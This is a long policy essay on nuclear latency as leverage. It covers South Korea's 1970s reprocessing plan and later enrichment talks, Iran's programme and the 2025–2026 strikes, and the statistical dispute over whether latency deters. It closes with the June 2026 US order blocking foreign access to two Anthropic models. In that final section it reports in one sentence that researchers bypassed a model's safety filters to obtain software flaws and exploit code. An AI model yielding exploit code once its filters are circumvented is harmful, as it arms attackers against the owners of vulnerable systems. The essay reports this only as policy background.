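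South Korean officials refused in September and October. They said the plant was for research and training, and asked why Washington let Japan buy a much larger one from France. Sneider replied that Japan was not on the Demilitarised Zone, the border with North Korea. When a visiting official offered to let American inspectors in, a State Department official answered that Washington was worried about having any plutonium plant in South Korea, however good the safeguards. A department memorandum in the National Security Archive warned that the plant and the gap between Seoul's assurances and its interest in weapons could erode American support for the alliance. This is the promise problem that Volpe describes, because Seoul could reassure Washington by cancelling the plant but not by accepting inspections.

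In November, Habib and Lord (1975) reported to Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* that Seoul was going ahead with the plant. They suspected that it was partly bluffing, and they wanted to keep up the pressure. Kissinger agreed on 2 December. A few days later the French company told a South Korean official that President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing was withholding his approval. Canada was also delaying its reactor sale. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976.

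### What South Korea got for stopping

According to the scholarship that Choi and Lee review, President Gerald Ford assured Seoul that he would keep American troops and tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea. The American and Canadian power reactors also went ahead, and both began commercial operation in 1983. In 1976, officials held two rounds of talks on further nuclear cooperation, but these did not lead to a better nuclear agreement.

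South Korea had already expected the reactors before the dispute, so getting them mostly just ended a punishment. Ford's assurance was worth more, but it did not bind the next president. In 1977 Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops, and he suspended the plan only in 1979, after a few thousand had left. Park did not fully keep his side of the deal either. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, South Korea's nuclear ambitions after 1975 led the United States to threaten to break the alliance. The weapons programme seems to have ended around 1981, after Park's assassination.

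The timing also makes it harder to read the whole programme as bargaining. Volpe writes that South Korea sought plutonium to prevent the withdrawal of American forces in the early 1970s. But the division left in 1971, before South Korea approached France, and Washington only realised what Park was doing in late 1974, so the programme could not have put pressure on it before then. At most, Park could hope to prevent later withdrawals. The best evidence that he was bargaining is his June 1975 interview with the *Washington Post*, in which he said that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

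Choi and Lee also think that South Korea was bargaining. In their account, Park's government was willing to stop in return for concessions and delayed cancelling to get more. But they conclude that the government gave up once it was clear that France would not deliver. Washington could offer Paris the help it wanted with missiles and computers. South Korea's threat therefore depended on a supplier that the United States could win over. A state whose AI option depends on imported chips has the same weakness.

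### Testing the theory

Volpe's theory would be in doubt if states with mature programmes regularly got more from their protectors than states with a first plant, or if states with no plant got just as much. It would also lose support if the archives showed that protectors had made the concessions for other reasons, as they mostly seem to have done over Okinawa. *Atomic Leverage* used the histories of South Korea, Japan and North Korea to work out which stage of a nuclear programme gives a state the most leverage, so those three cases cannot independently confirm the theory. Volpe's book *Leveraging Latency* (2023) covers Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran, according to the New Books Network.

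West Germany fits the theory moderately well. It promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, but in the 1960s it wanted a say over NATO's weapons and was slow to accept the nonproliferation treaty. It was then developing centrifuges and building a pilot reprocessing plant, which put it close to the level of latency that Volpe considers best for bargaining. It obtained a permanent seat in NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group and inspections that ran largely through Euratom, but not the jointly owned nuclear fleet it had hoped for. It signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. But Washington had other reasons to give West Germany a larger role, especially after France left NATO's military command in 1966. West Germany later built larger plants but stopped using its latency as a threat, so we cannot tell whether the extra latency would have weakened its bargaining position.

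Some explanations of South Korea's restraint give this kind of bargaining little role. Choi and Lee summarise a 2009 argument by the political scientist Etel Solingen that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan gave up weapons because they depended on a US-led world market and could have lost access to it. If so, South Korea would probably have stopped even without a reward. Ford's assurance is some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since Washington evidently thought economic pressure alone might not be enough.

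### The experiments revealed in 2004

In August 2004, soon after accepting an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, South Korea told the IAEA about nuclear experiments it should have declared years earlier. Scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, about 125,000 times as much. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

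That November the IAEA's director general called the failure to report a matter of serious concern. The agency's Board of Governors did not formally find South Korea in noncompliance or refer it to the UN Security Council, steps it later took with Iran. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, argued that politics played the dominant role in the decision. South Korea was a well-connected American ally, but it had also itself disclosed the work, and the quantities of nuclear material were very small.

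The experiments did not strengthen South Korea's bargaining position, because they could not add to a threat while they were secret and made its promises harder to believe once they were known. The laser work also conflicted with a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had agreed not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

### From Yoon's threat to the 2025 understanding

President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea might build nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat worsened. In April he reaffirmed that South Korea would stay in the nonproliferation treaty, and the United States agreed to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group and to send a nuclear-armed submarine, which reached Busan in July. Yoon's threat and then his promise brought a reward within months, although South Korea had no enrichment or reprocessing plant. The theory can accommodate this, as the reward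 was small since Washington kept full control of its weapons. But it suggests that a worried ally can gain something with only public anxiety and a strong industrial base.

South Korea next asked for the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Its 2015 nuclear agreement with the United States did not permit either. According to Davenport's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* (2025), the agreement set up a joint commission that could identify an acceptable option, with enrichment capped at 20 per cent uranium-235. Weapons use roughly 90 per cent, but enriching natural uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade. The cap would therefore offer limited protection if South Korea built up a large stock near the limit and then decided to make weapons.

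President Donald Trump and President Lee Jae Myung met in October 2025, and their governments published the terms in November. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025), the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the existing agreement and subject to American law. The United States still has to consent to these activities. The wording on submarines is firmer, since the United States "has given approval" for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines and will work with it on ways to obtain fuel.

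The same document includes $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. In the 1970s Seoul used the prospect of a plutonium plant to bargain for protection. Now it wants Washington's consent to such plants, and its main bargaining tool is money. Threatening to build a bomb would make that consent harder to get. Eliot Kang, a former US assistant secretary of state, warned in June 2026 that talk of nuclear arms could complicate the negotiations (Lee, 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*).

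Progress has been slow. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park Ji-won, 2026) reports that formal negotiations opened in Seoul on 2 June. In September the two governments were still discussing how to revise the 2015 agreement, according to *US ambassador, Seoul's vice FM discuss implementation of summit agreements* (The Korea Times, 2026). By November the negotiations had effectively stalled, and the presidential National Security Office acknowledged that delays in the investment projects were holding them up, according to *Seoul's deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* (Ji, 2026). The security and investment commitments are not legally conditional on one another, but in practice the two governments have treated them as linked.

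The submarines need a separate deal because the 2015 agreement bans military use of the material it covers. South Korea's arms procurement agency approved the basic plan on 6 November, and the government wants the first submarine in service in the late 2030s. But *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that Seoul still has no agreement on American fuel. The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Shin Beom-chul, a former South Korean vice defence minister, told Bahk that the party's many nonproliferation advocates could lead to more constraints on both the submarines and the revised agreement.

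### Energy policy or hedging?

Most South Koreans say they want their country to have nuclear weapons. Support was about 60 per cent in polls during the 2017 crisis with North Korea and over 76 per cent in a 2023 poll. Questions that leave out sanctions and the possible loss of American troops probably overstate support for an actual programme. Even so, public opinion is a much smaller obstacle than in Japan.

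The government denies that latency is its aim. Wi Sung-lac, the national security adviser, said in November 2025 that enrichment and reprocessing had "nothing to do with nuclear potential", according to Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025). He said the purpose was purely economic and complained that linking the two only complicated matters. A year later South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Kang Kyung-wha, wrote in the *Washington Post* that progress on submarines and civil nuclear energy would strengthen the alliance, as iNews24 reported.

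South Korea has real energy reasons to want the plants. Davenport notes that it wants to manage its used fuel and to supply enriched uranium for the reactors it exports. But the denials are weak evidence of its intentions, because a government that was hedging would have to say the same thing to get American consent. They also don't settle what a later president might do with the plants.

The plants would shorten South Korea's breakout time whatever their purpose. Burr cites a 2016 estimate in the newspaper *Chosun Ilbo* that the country would need six months to produce fissile material and another six to nine to develop a detonation device, or about a year and a half in all. Six months is very optimistic for a country with no enrichment or reprocessing plant, because states have typically taken years to master either technique. With a working plant, six months would be realistic, and designing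 the weapon would probably take longer than making the material.

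## Iran and the wider record: does latency protect or provoke?

Japan and South Korea developed their nuclear options under American protection, but Iran has no protector. It has been hostile to the United States since its 1979 revolution, and the partnership treaty it signed with Russia in January 2025 does not commit either country to defend the other. By mid-2025 Iran could have made enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb within days, and Israel and the United States then attacked it twice in less than a year. Latency did not keep Iran safe, but one case cannot show whether it usually protects states or provokes attacks on them, and scholars who have compared all the latent states disagree.

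### Hidden plants and the 2015 deal

The United States helped Iran's nuclear programme from the 1950s until the revolution. Iran began to turn it towards weapons during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, according to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak, which could support a reactor suited to making plutonium. US intelligence later judged that Iran had run a secret weapons programme until the autumn of 2003 and then halted it. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another enrichment plant, Fordow, which the United States had known about for three years. It was about 90 metres inside a mountain near Qom.

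Fordow was too small to fuel a power station but large enough to supply a weapons programme, and Iran had hidden it. After the site was exposed, few Western governments believed Iran only wanted electricity. The UN Security Council had been imposing sanctions since 2006, and in 2012 American and European sanctions roughly halved Iran's oil exports.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. For ten years it would enrich uranium with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, and enrich nothing at Fordow. It also removed the core of the Arak reactor and accepted much closer inspection. In return, the other governments lifted most of their nuclear sanctions.

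American officials wanted Iran to need at least a year to make the material for one bomb, up from two or three months. They called this breakout time, although it leaves out the work of building the weapon. A rough calculation shows how the limits produced a year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium takes about 5,400 of them. The stock Iran could keep already contained about 900 units of work, and each old centrifuge did about 0.9 units a year:

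(5,400 − 900) ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) ≈ 1 year

### From 3.67 to 60 per cent

Many of the deal's limits had expiry dates, and it never won lasting support in American politics, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* points out. Trump withdrew from it in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April, and cut back the inspectors' access.

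Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapon grade. Finishing one significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, takes only about 60 more units of enrichment work. Even the old centrifuges allowed under the nuclear deal could have done that in about five days, once Iran had rearranged them. By 2025 Iran had many more centrifuges, and better ones. In May of that year the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran probably needed less than a week to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb. The IAEA put the 60 per cent stock at about 440 kg in mid-June, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment.

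Iran still had no bomb, and in March 2025 US intelligence told Congress that it was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the weapons programme halted in 2003. Estimates of how long Iran would need to build the weapon itself ranged from months to about three years. Iran could therefore make the fissile material with almost no delay, but still faced most of the wait for a usable bomb.

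### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, hitting Natanz and other sites and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Brewer (2026) finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025. For a while, Iranian leaders seemed to think that their latency was deterring attack. In May 2024 an adviser to Khamenei said that Iran would change its nuclear doctrine if its existence came under threat. As Iran's conflict with Israel went badly, its leaders apparently concluded that such talk could provoke the attack they feared. They tried to calm tensions while quietly advancing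 the work needed to turn uranium into a weapon. The weapons work was risky too, and Israel cited intelligence about such work when it attacked.

The NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* describes how Iran also lost its other defences in those years. Israel crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest partner, and the fall of Syria's president Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 cut one of Iran's main routes to the group. Israel had also damaged Iran's air defences. Iran's enrichment gave Israel a motive for war, and these losses made war much less risky for Israel than it would have been a few years earlier.

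The second attack is harder to blame on latency. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a joint operation that killed Khamenei and other senior officials. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the case for bombing grew stronger after mass protests in January persuaded many people in Washington and Tel Aviv that the regime was close to collapse. Ending the nuclear programme was one of four objectives Trump set for the war, according to Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy. The others were destroying Iran's missiles, cutting its support for militias and bringing down the regime.

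### What Iran got for its latency

Iran's clearest gain from latency was the 2015 deal. After years of negotiations, six powers that had sanctioned Iran heavily let it keep enriching uranium. But the American part of the sanctions relief lasted only from January 2016 until 2018. Latency may also have helped delay an open attack. Israel considered one around 2010 to 2012 and held back, but American opposition and the threat of retaliation by Hezbollah explain that restraint at least as well.

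The harm was far greater. Iran endured years of sanctions, sabotage of its centrifuges, the assassination of its scientists and two attacks on its territory. UN sanctions returned in September 2025. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer was confident that no country would want to copy Iran.

The attacks also left the future of Iran's nuclear programme unresolved. The Pentagon estimated that the June 2025 strikes had set the programme back by up to two years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) argued that Iran could still rebuild and might now be more motivated to do so. Iran restricted inspections after the strikes, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the highly enriched uranium was. Defense Priorities judges that the 2026 war also failed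 to end the programme.

*From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), an analysis for an Israeli institute, reports that the attacks strengthened calls in Iran to reconsider the policy of stopping at the threshold. Iranians were still debating this in August 2026. According to Iran International's summary of his work, the American analyst Michael Eisenstadt wrote after the 2025 strikes that the strikes could help those who want a bomb, but could also make hedging more attractive, because Israel and the United States might detect and bomb any attempt to build one.

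### How a bomb that does not exist could deter

The idea that latency can deter is older than Iran's programme. In 1984 the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that each would know that attacking another could still lead to nuclear retaliation. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz replied that this would be unstable, because everyone would rush to rearm in a crisis. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* takes a position between the two and describes three ways latency might deter when some states do have bombs.

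| Form of deterrence | What the attacker has to fear | What visible restraint does |
|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | The state will build a bomb because of the attack | Makes it possible, since the attacker must expect the state to stay unarmed otherwise |
| Delayed attack | The state will build a bomb during the war and use it | Lowers the risk of a preventive strike |
| Doubt | The state may secretly have a bomb already | Weakens it by removing the doubt |

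In 1977 a Yugoslav general openly threatened that his country would start making nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said that whether this happened depended least of all on Yugoslavia. The 1991 Gulf War shows that doubt about whether a state already has a nuclear weapon does not always deter an attack. Saddam Hussein had started a crash programme to build one bomb by April, and the American commander worried that Iraqi forces might already have something to use against his troops. The coalition attacked anyway and won before April.

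The basic weakness of threatening to build a bomb is that the punishment would come much later. An attacker may overlook it, expect to prevent it, or care less about it because another leader will be in office by then. Fuhrmann adds that building a bomb has serious drawbacks for the state that makes the threat, so others will not believe the threat over a minor dispute. For example, when Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody expected Japan to build a bomb in response.

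He therefore sets three conditions for success. The state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its adversaries know about. The stakes must be high enough to make the threat believable. The state should also show restraint, for example by accepting inspection and avoiding work that is useful only for building a bomb.

Restraint matters so much because a possible attacker compares the chance of the state getting a bomb if left alone, *n*, with the chance if attacked, *a*. If the bomb would do the attacker harm *H*, attacking changes the expected harm from the bomb by (*a* − *n*) × *H*. To use invented numbers, *n* might be 2 per cent and *a* 40 per cent for a state that looks content without a bomb, which makes attacking look unwise. For a state that looks determined to build one, an attacker might put *n* at 70 per cent and think that bombing would cut the chance to 40. The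 change in expected harm is then negative, and the state's latency becomes a reason to attack. Volpe's trade-off between threats and promises depends on a similar gap.

Israel's government evidently saw Iran in the second way. The other two forms of deterrence did not help Iran either. Few foreign officials thought it already had a bomb, and it could not have built and used one during the twelve-day war. Fuhrmann says that latency can guard against a fast invasion only if the state is within days of a finished weapon. Iran was within days only of having the material for one.

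### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that preventive attacks are relatively rare. A database he compiled with the political scientist Sarah Kreps contains eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a state seriously considered attacking an adversary's nuclear plants. States consider such attacks much more often than they carry them out. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, both before they had started up.

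Fuhrmann argues that having enrichment or reprocessing plants should make an attack less attractive. By the time a state can run them, it usually has several sites and may have undiscovered ones. Centrifuges are easy to move, and in 1991 an Iraqi scientist buried centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. The state's engineers also know how to rebuild. Bombing a working nuclear site could also spread radioactive material.

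The June 2025 strikes weaken this argument without refuting it. Israel and the United States attacked working enrichment plants, including one deep inside a mountain. However, such plants contain much less radioactivity than a running reactor, and the attackers did not strike Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr. Iran's knowledge and at least some of its uranium probably survived, as Fuhrmann would expect. That made the damage less permanent, but it did not prevent the attack. A government that expects to bomb again every few years may consider a delay good enough.

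Bombing can also increase a state's determination. Iraq tried hard to build a weapon in the decade after 1981, this time mostly in secret. Defeat in the Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed finally stopped it.

No American ally has suffered a preventive attack on its own nuclear programme since 1945. South Korea instead faced threats to its alliance and its reactor loans. Most middle powers considering AI hedging are American partners, so that kind of pressure is a more relevant precedent for them than the bombing of Iran.

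### The statistical dispute

Fuhrmann and Tkach reported in 2015 that other states were less likely to start military disputes with latent states. But Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were about as likely as others to be targets of violent disputes, and no better at forcing concessions through threats. They were also more likely to face American sanctions, and they started more disputes. Mehta and Whitlark expected latency to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal, and it has, although the deal itself did not last.

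Fuhrmann returned to the question in his 2024 book, using his newer list of 33 countries. In the main statistical chapter, *Reaping Rewards*, he tests what happens to deadly military disputes, crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments after a state becomes latent. He separates states that were trying to build a bomb from states that were not.

Fuhrmann measured foreign policy preferences by how similarly pairs of rivals voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He compared the change in a pair's voting after one rival became latent with the change in comparable pairs over the same years. In a talk about the book, he said that the rivals' positions became 8 to 12 per cent more similar over at least the next six years if the latent state showed restraint. He said they became 10 to 32 per cent less similar if it was racing for a bomb.

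The other results follow the same pattern. Restrained latent states had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. American allies eventually got more American troops. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably, ran a significant risk of preventive attack and set off arms races.

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. If latency cut the risk of attack by a fifth for restrained states and raised it by a fifth for an equal number of others, a study that pooled them would find no effect. Mehta and Whitlark's result for targets is therefore compatible with Fuhrmann's. Their finding on sanctions is too, because a state's latency might make a neighbour more cautious while leading Washington to impose sanctions on that state.

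The studies also measure different things. Mehta and Whitlark looked at violent disputes, whereas Fuhrmann and Tkach included threats and shows of force. A government gives up very little by voting with another at the United Nations, so more similar voting is weak evidence that a rival has given up plans to attack.

Their methods deal differently with the fact that states often seek latency because they feel threatened. A simple comparison could make latency look like the cause of a danger that existed before it. Fuhrmann's before-and-after design controls for lasting differences between pairs of rivals, but it cannot fully account for a threat that grew just as the state was building its plant, or for tensions that began to ease at the same time.

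Both sides can be right, one about the average latent state and the other about the restrained one. It is harder to know which states were restrained. Fuhrmann coded what each government was doing, but deterrence depends on what its adversaries believed. He accepts that even officials within one country disagree about this, as Israelis did about Iran, and he calls his statistics secondary to his case studies. In those cases, Spanish officials thought their latency deterred countries in North Africa, and a 1978 Brazilian document said latency increased Brazil's bargaining power. The cases show that governments believe in latent deterrence, but it is much harder to find an adversary that admits another state's latency made it hold back.

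### Secrecy, leaders and regimes

The United States seems more willing to cooperate with states that are open about their nuclear plants. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a 2021 paper by Mehta, Whitlark and Eleonora Mattiacci, used records of diplomatic events to study American offers of cooperation. The United States made more offers to states that openly had laboratory-scale enrichment or reprocessing plants. It made fewer to states that tried to hide such plants, whether they were laboratory-scale or larger pilot plants.

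This fits Iran, whose worst crises with Washington often followed the discovery of something hidden. But the offers may show that the United States was worried and wanted to induce restraint; they do not show that the latent states ended up better off. South Korea's experience in the 1970s also suggests that Washington can stop tolerating an open project before the state has a working plant.

In a later study, *How leader's type shapes the effect of nuclear latency on dispute involvement*, Jones, Mattiacci and Nordstrom scored leaders on how willing they seemed to use force. Among states without latency, the more hawkish leaders started more disputes. Among latent states, hawkish and less hawkish leaders did not reliably differ, because latency was associated with more disputes under both. Neither latency nor leader type had a clear effect on how often a state was targeted.

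Regime type may explain some of the aggression. A separate analysis of pairs of states from 1945 to 2000 estimates that latency raises a state's yearly chance of starting a dispute with a given other state from about 0.015 to 0.021 per cent, a 40 per cent increase in a very small risk. The effect is clear only in strongly personalist dictatorships, where one ruler faces few checks. Unlike Jones and colleagues, this analysis also finds that latent states are attacked less often. Both use Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, so whether latency appears to protect or provoke depends on how researchers organise the same historical record.

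Some evidence also weighs against Fuhrmann's emphasis on restraint. Research on leaders' backgrounds finds that states developing nuclear capacity attract more disputes if their leader is a former rebel, while costly signals of peaceful intent do not clearly change what others believe. If that is right, a state with a bad reputation may gain little by behaving well. Iran's experience gives this some support, since Iran kept to the deal between 2016 and 2018 and the United States left anyway.

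### A few dozen countries

These datasets have tens of thousands of rows because they pair each latent state with every other country for every year, but only 33 countries became latent, and attacks on nuclear plants are even rarer. Dividing those 33 countries by restraint, regime and size of plant leaves a handful in each group, so one or two doubtful codings could change a result.

Ten of the 33 latent states went on to build weapons, in some cases probably because latency did not make them feel safe enough. Once armed, they no longer counted as latent, so the states that remain may make latency look more satisfactory than it was. Many of the most restrained states also had American protection. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, the three countries Fuhrmann considers best placed to benefit from latency, are all American allies, and if nobody attacks them, the alliance is a simpler explanation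 than latency.

Iran comes closest to a test of latency without a protector, but the data in all these statistical studies end before the attacks on it. The case neither clearly supports nor clearly refutes Fuhrmann's theory, because Iran showed restraint in some ways but not others. It stayed in the nonproliferation treaty and built no bomb, but it also enriched uranium far beyond any plausible civilian need and limited inspections. In early 2025, the theory would have predicted that an attack was unlikely if Iran was classified as restrained, but that it was in serious danger if it was classified as racing toward a bomb. To learn much from the next case, scholars would have to classify the state before they know whether it has been attacked.

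## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to two AI models

An AI hedger worries that a supplier state may stop selling it chips or switch off the models it uses, and the United States has given middle powers reason to worry about both. In January 2025 it published a plan to ration chips by country, which it dropped before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered a company to stop serving two leading models to foreigners, and the models went offline for almost three weeks.

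### The diffusion framework

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen favoured partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union, could buy American AI chips almost without limit. About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, could in effect buy none. Every other country was in a middle group whose purchases were capped.

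A middle-group country could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips in total up to the end of 2027, or twice that if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Small orders did not count, and companies that passed a security review could get more. The framework treated closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations as the sensitive ones, so we can ask how long 50,000 chips would need to train a model of that size. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, the answer is:

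10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

The cap would therefore have let a middle-group country train one such model if it used all its chips for two months and served no users during that time. But the country could not have kept up with the frontier for long.

The framework also required a licence to send the weights (parameters) of those closed models abroad, with exemptions for companies based in favoured countries. It did not cover open-weight models, and it let American companies sell foreigners access to closed models over the internet.

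The middle group included close allies such as Israel and the NATO members Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the group, so the framework divided the EU's single market, in which goods and services otherwise move freely. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and Polish ministers also protested.

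The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind the framework. Its main objection, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), was the burden on American companies, but it also said that ranking dozens of countries as second-tier would have damaged relations with them. The framework had given governments in the middle group four months' notice and a published text they could dispute, neither of which they had in June 2026.

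### From wider access to none

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times list relayed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also about to join.

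Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had filters to block dangerous requests about hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use either model, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, as it explained that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

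US organisations were the first to regain access. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the partners whose access the company restored as US organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable remained barred until 30 June, when he lifted the controls on both models. It returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government to give its foreign partners access to Mythos 5.

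OpenAI accepted a milder limit in the same weeks. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model, to about 20 organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company shared their names with the government. OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the long-term default. There was no export order, and most Americans also had to wait for access.

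The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. That may be correct in law, but OpenAI's consent was probably not entirely free, because it had just seen what happened to a competitor that, by the administration's account, had refused to pause a release.

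### Controlling a running service

Export controls usually apply to things a company hands over, such as a chip, a blueprint or a file. A foreign user of Fable receives only text, and the model's weights never leave Anthropic's control. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", which is how the letter could apply to foreigners living in the United States. It was much less clear that using a model counts as receiving technology.

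The letter departed from earlier practice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user never receives the software or the technology behind it. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access. This suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department did not yet have that power.

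The letter cited two sources of authority: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert said the department had never used the 2018 power, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about military-intelligence users, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner in the world on that basis.

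The department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. It had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn this letter, arguing that it exceeded the government's legal powers. The government withdrew the order within weeks, so the courts may never decide the question. Even a strong legal case would have been little help to an ally, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court would have taken much longer to rule.

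### Why the government acted

The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might gain access to the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, blocking this technique denied China very little.

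The government had a stronger argument than the Amazon report alone. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the filters kept those abilities from Fable's users, and the company accepts that no filter is likely to be perfect. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk.

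These are sensible reasons for delaying a release, but they don't explain a ban by nationality. An American criminal could use the same technique, while a Japanese power company looking for its own weaknesses lost access to the model. The ban probably had more to do with the law than with any judgement about allies. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary testing before release. The official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause, although a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Export controls were the compulsory power available, and they apply to foreigners.

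Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that retaliation was not the whole explanation, but officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly because of the dispute.

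Kessler also confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement. The State Department, which manages America's alliances, therefore had no guaranteed say in an order that affected all of them.

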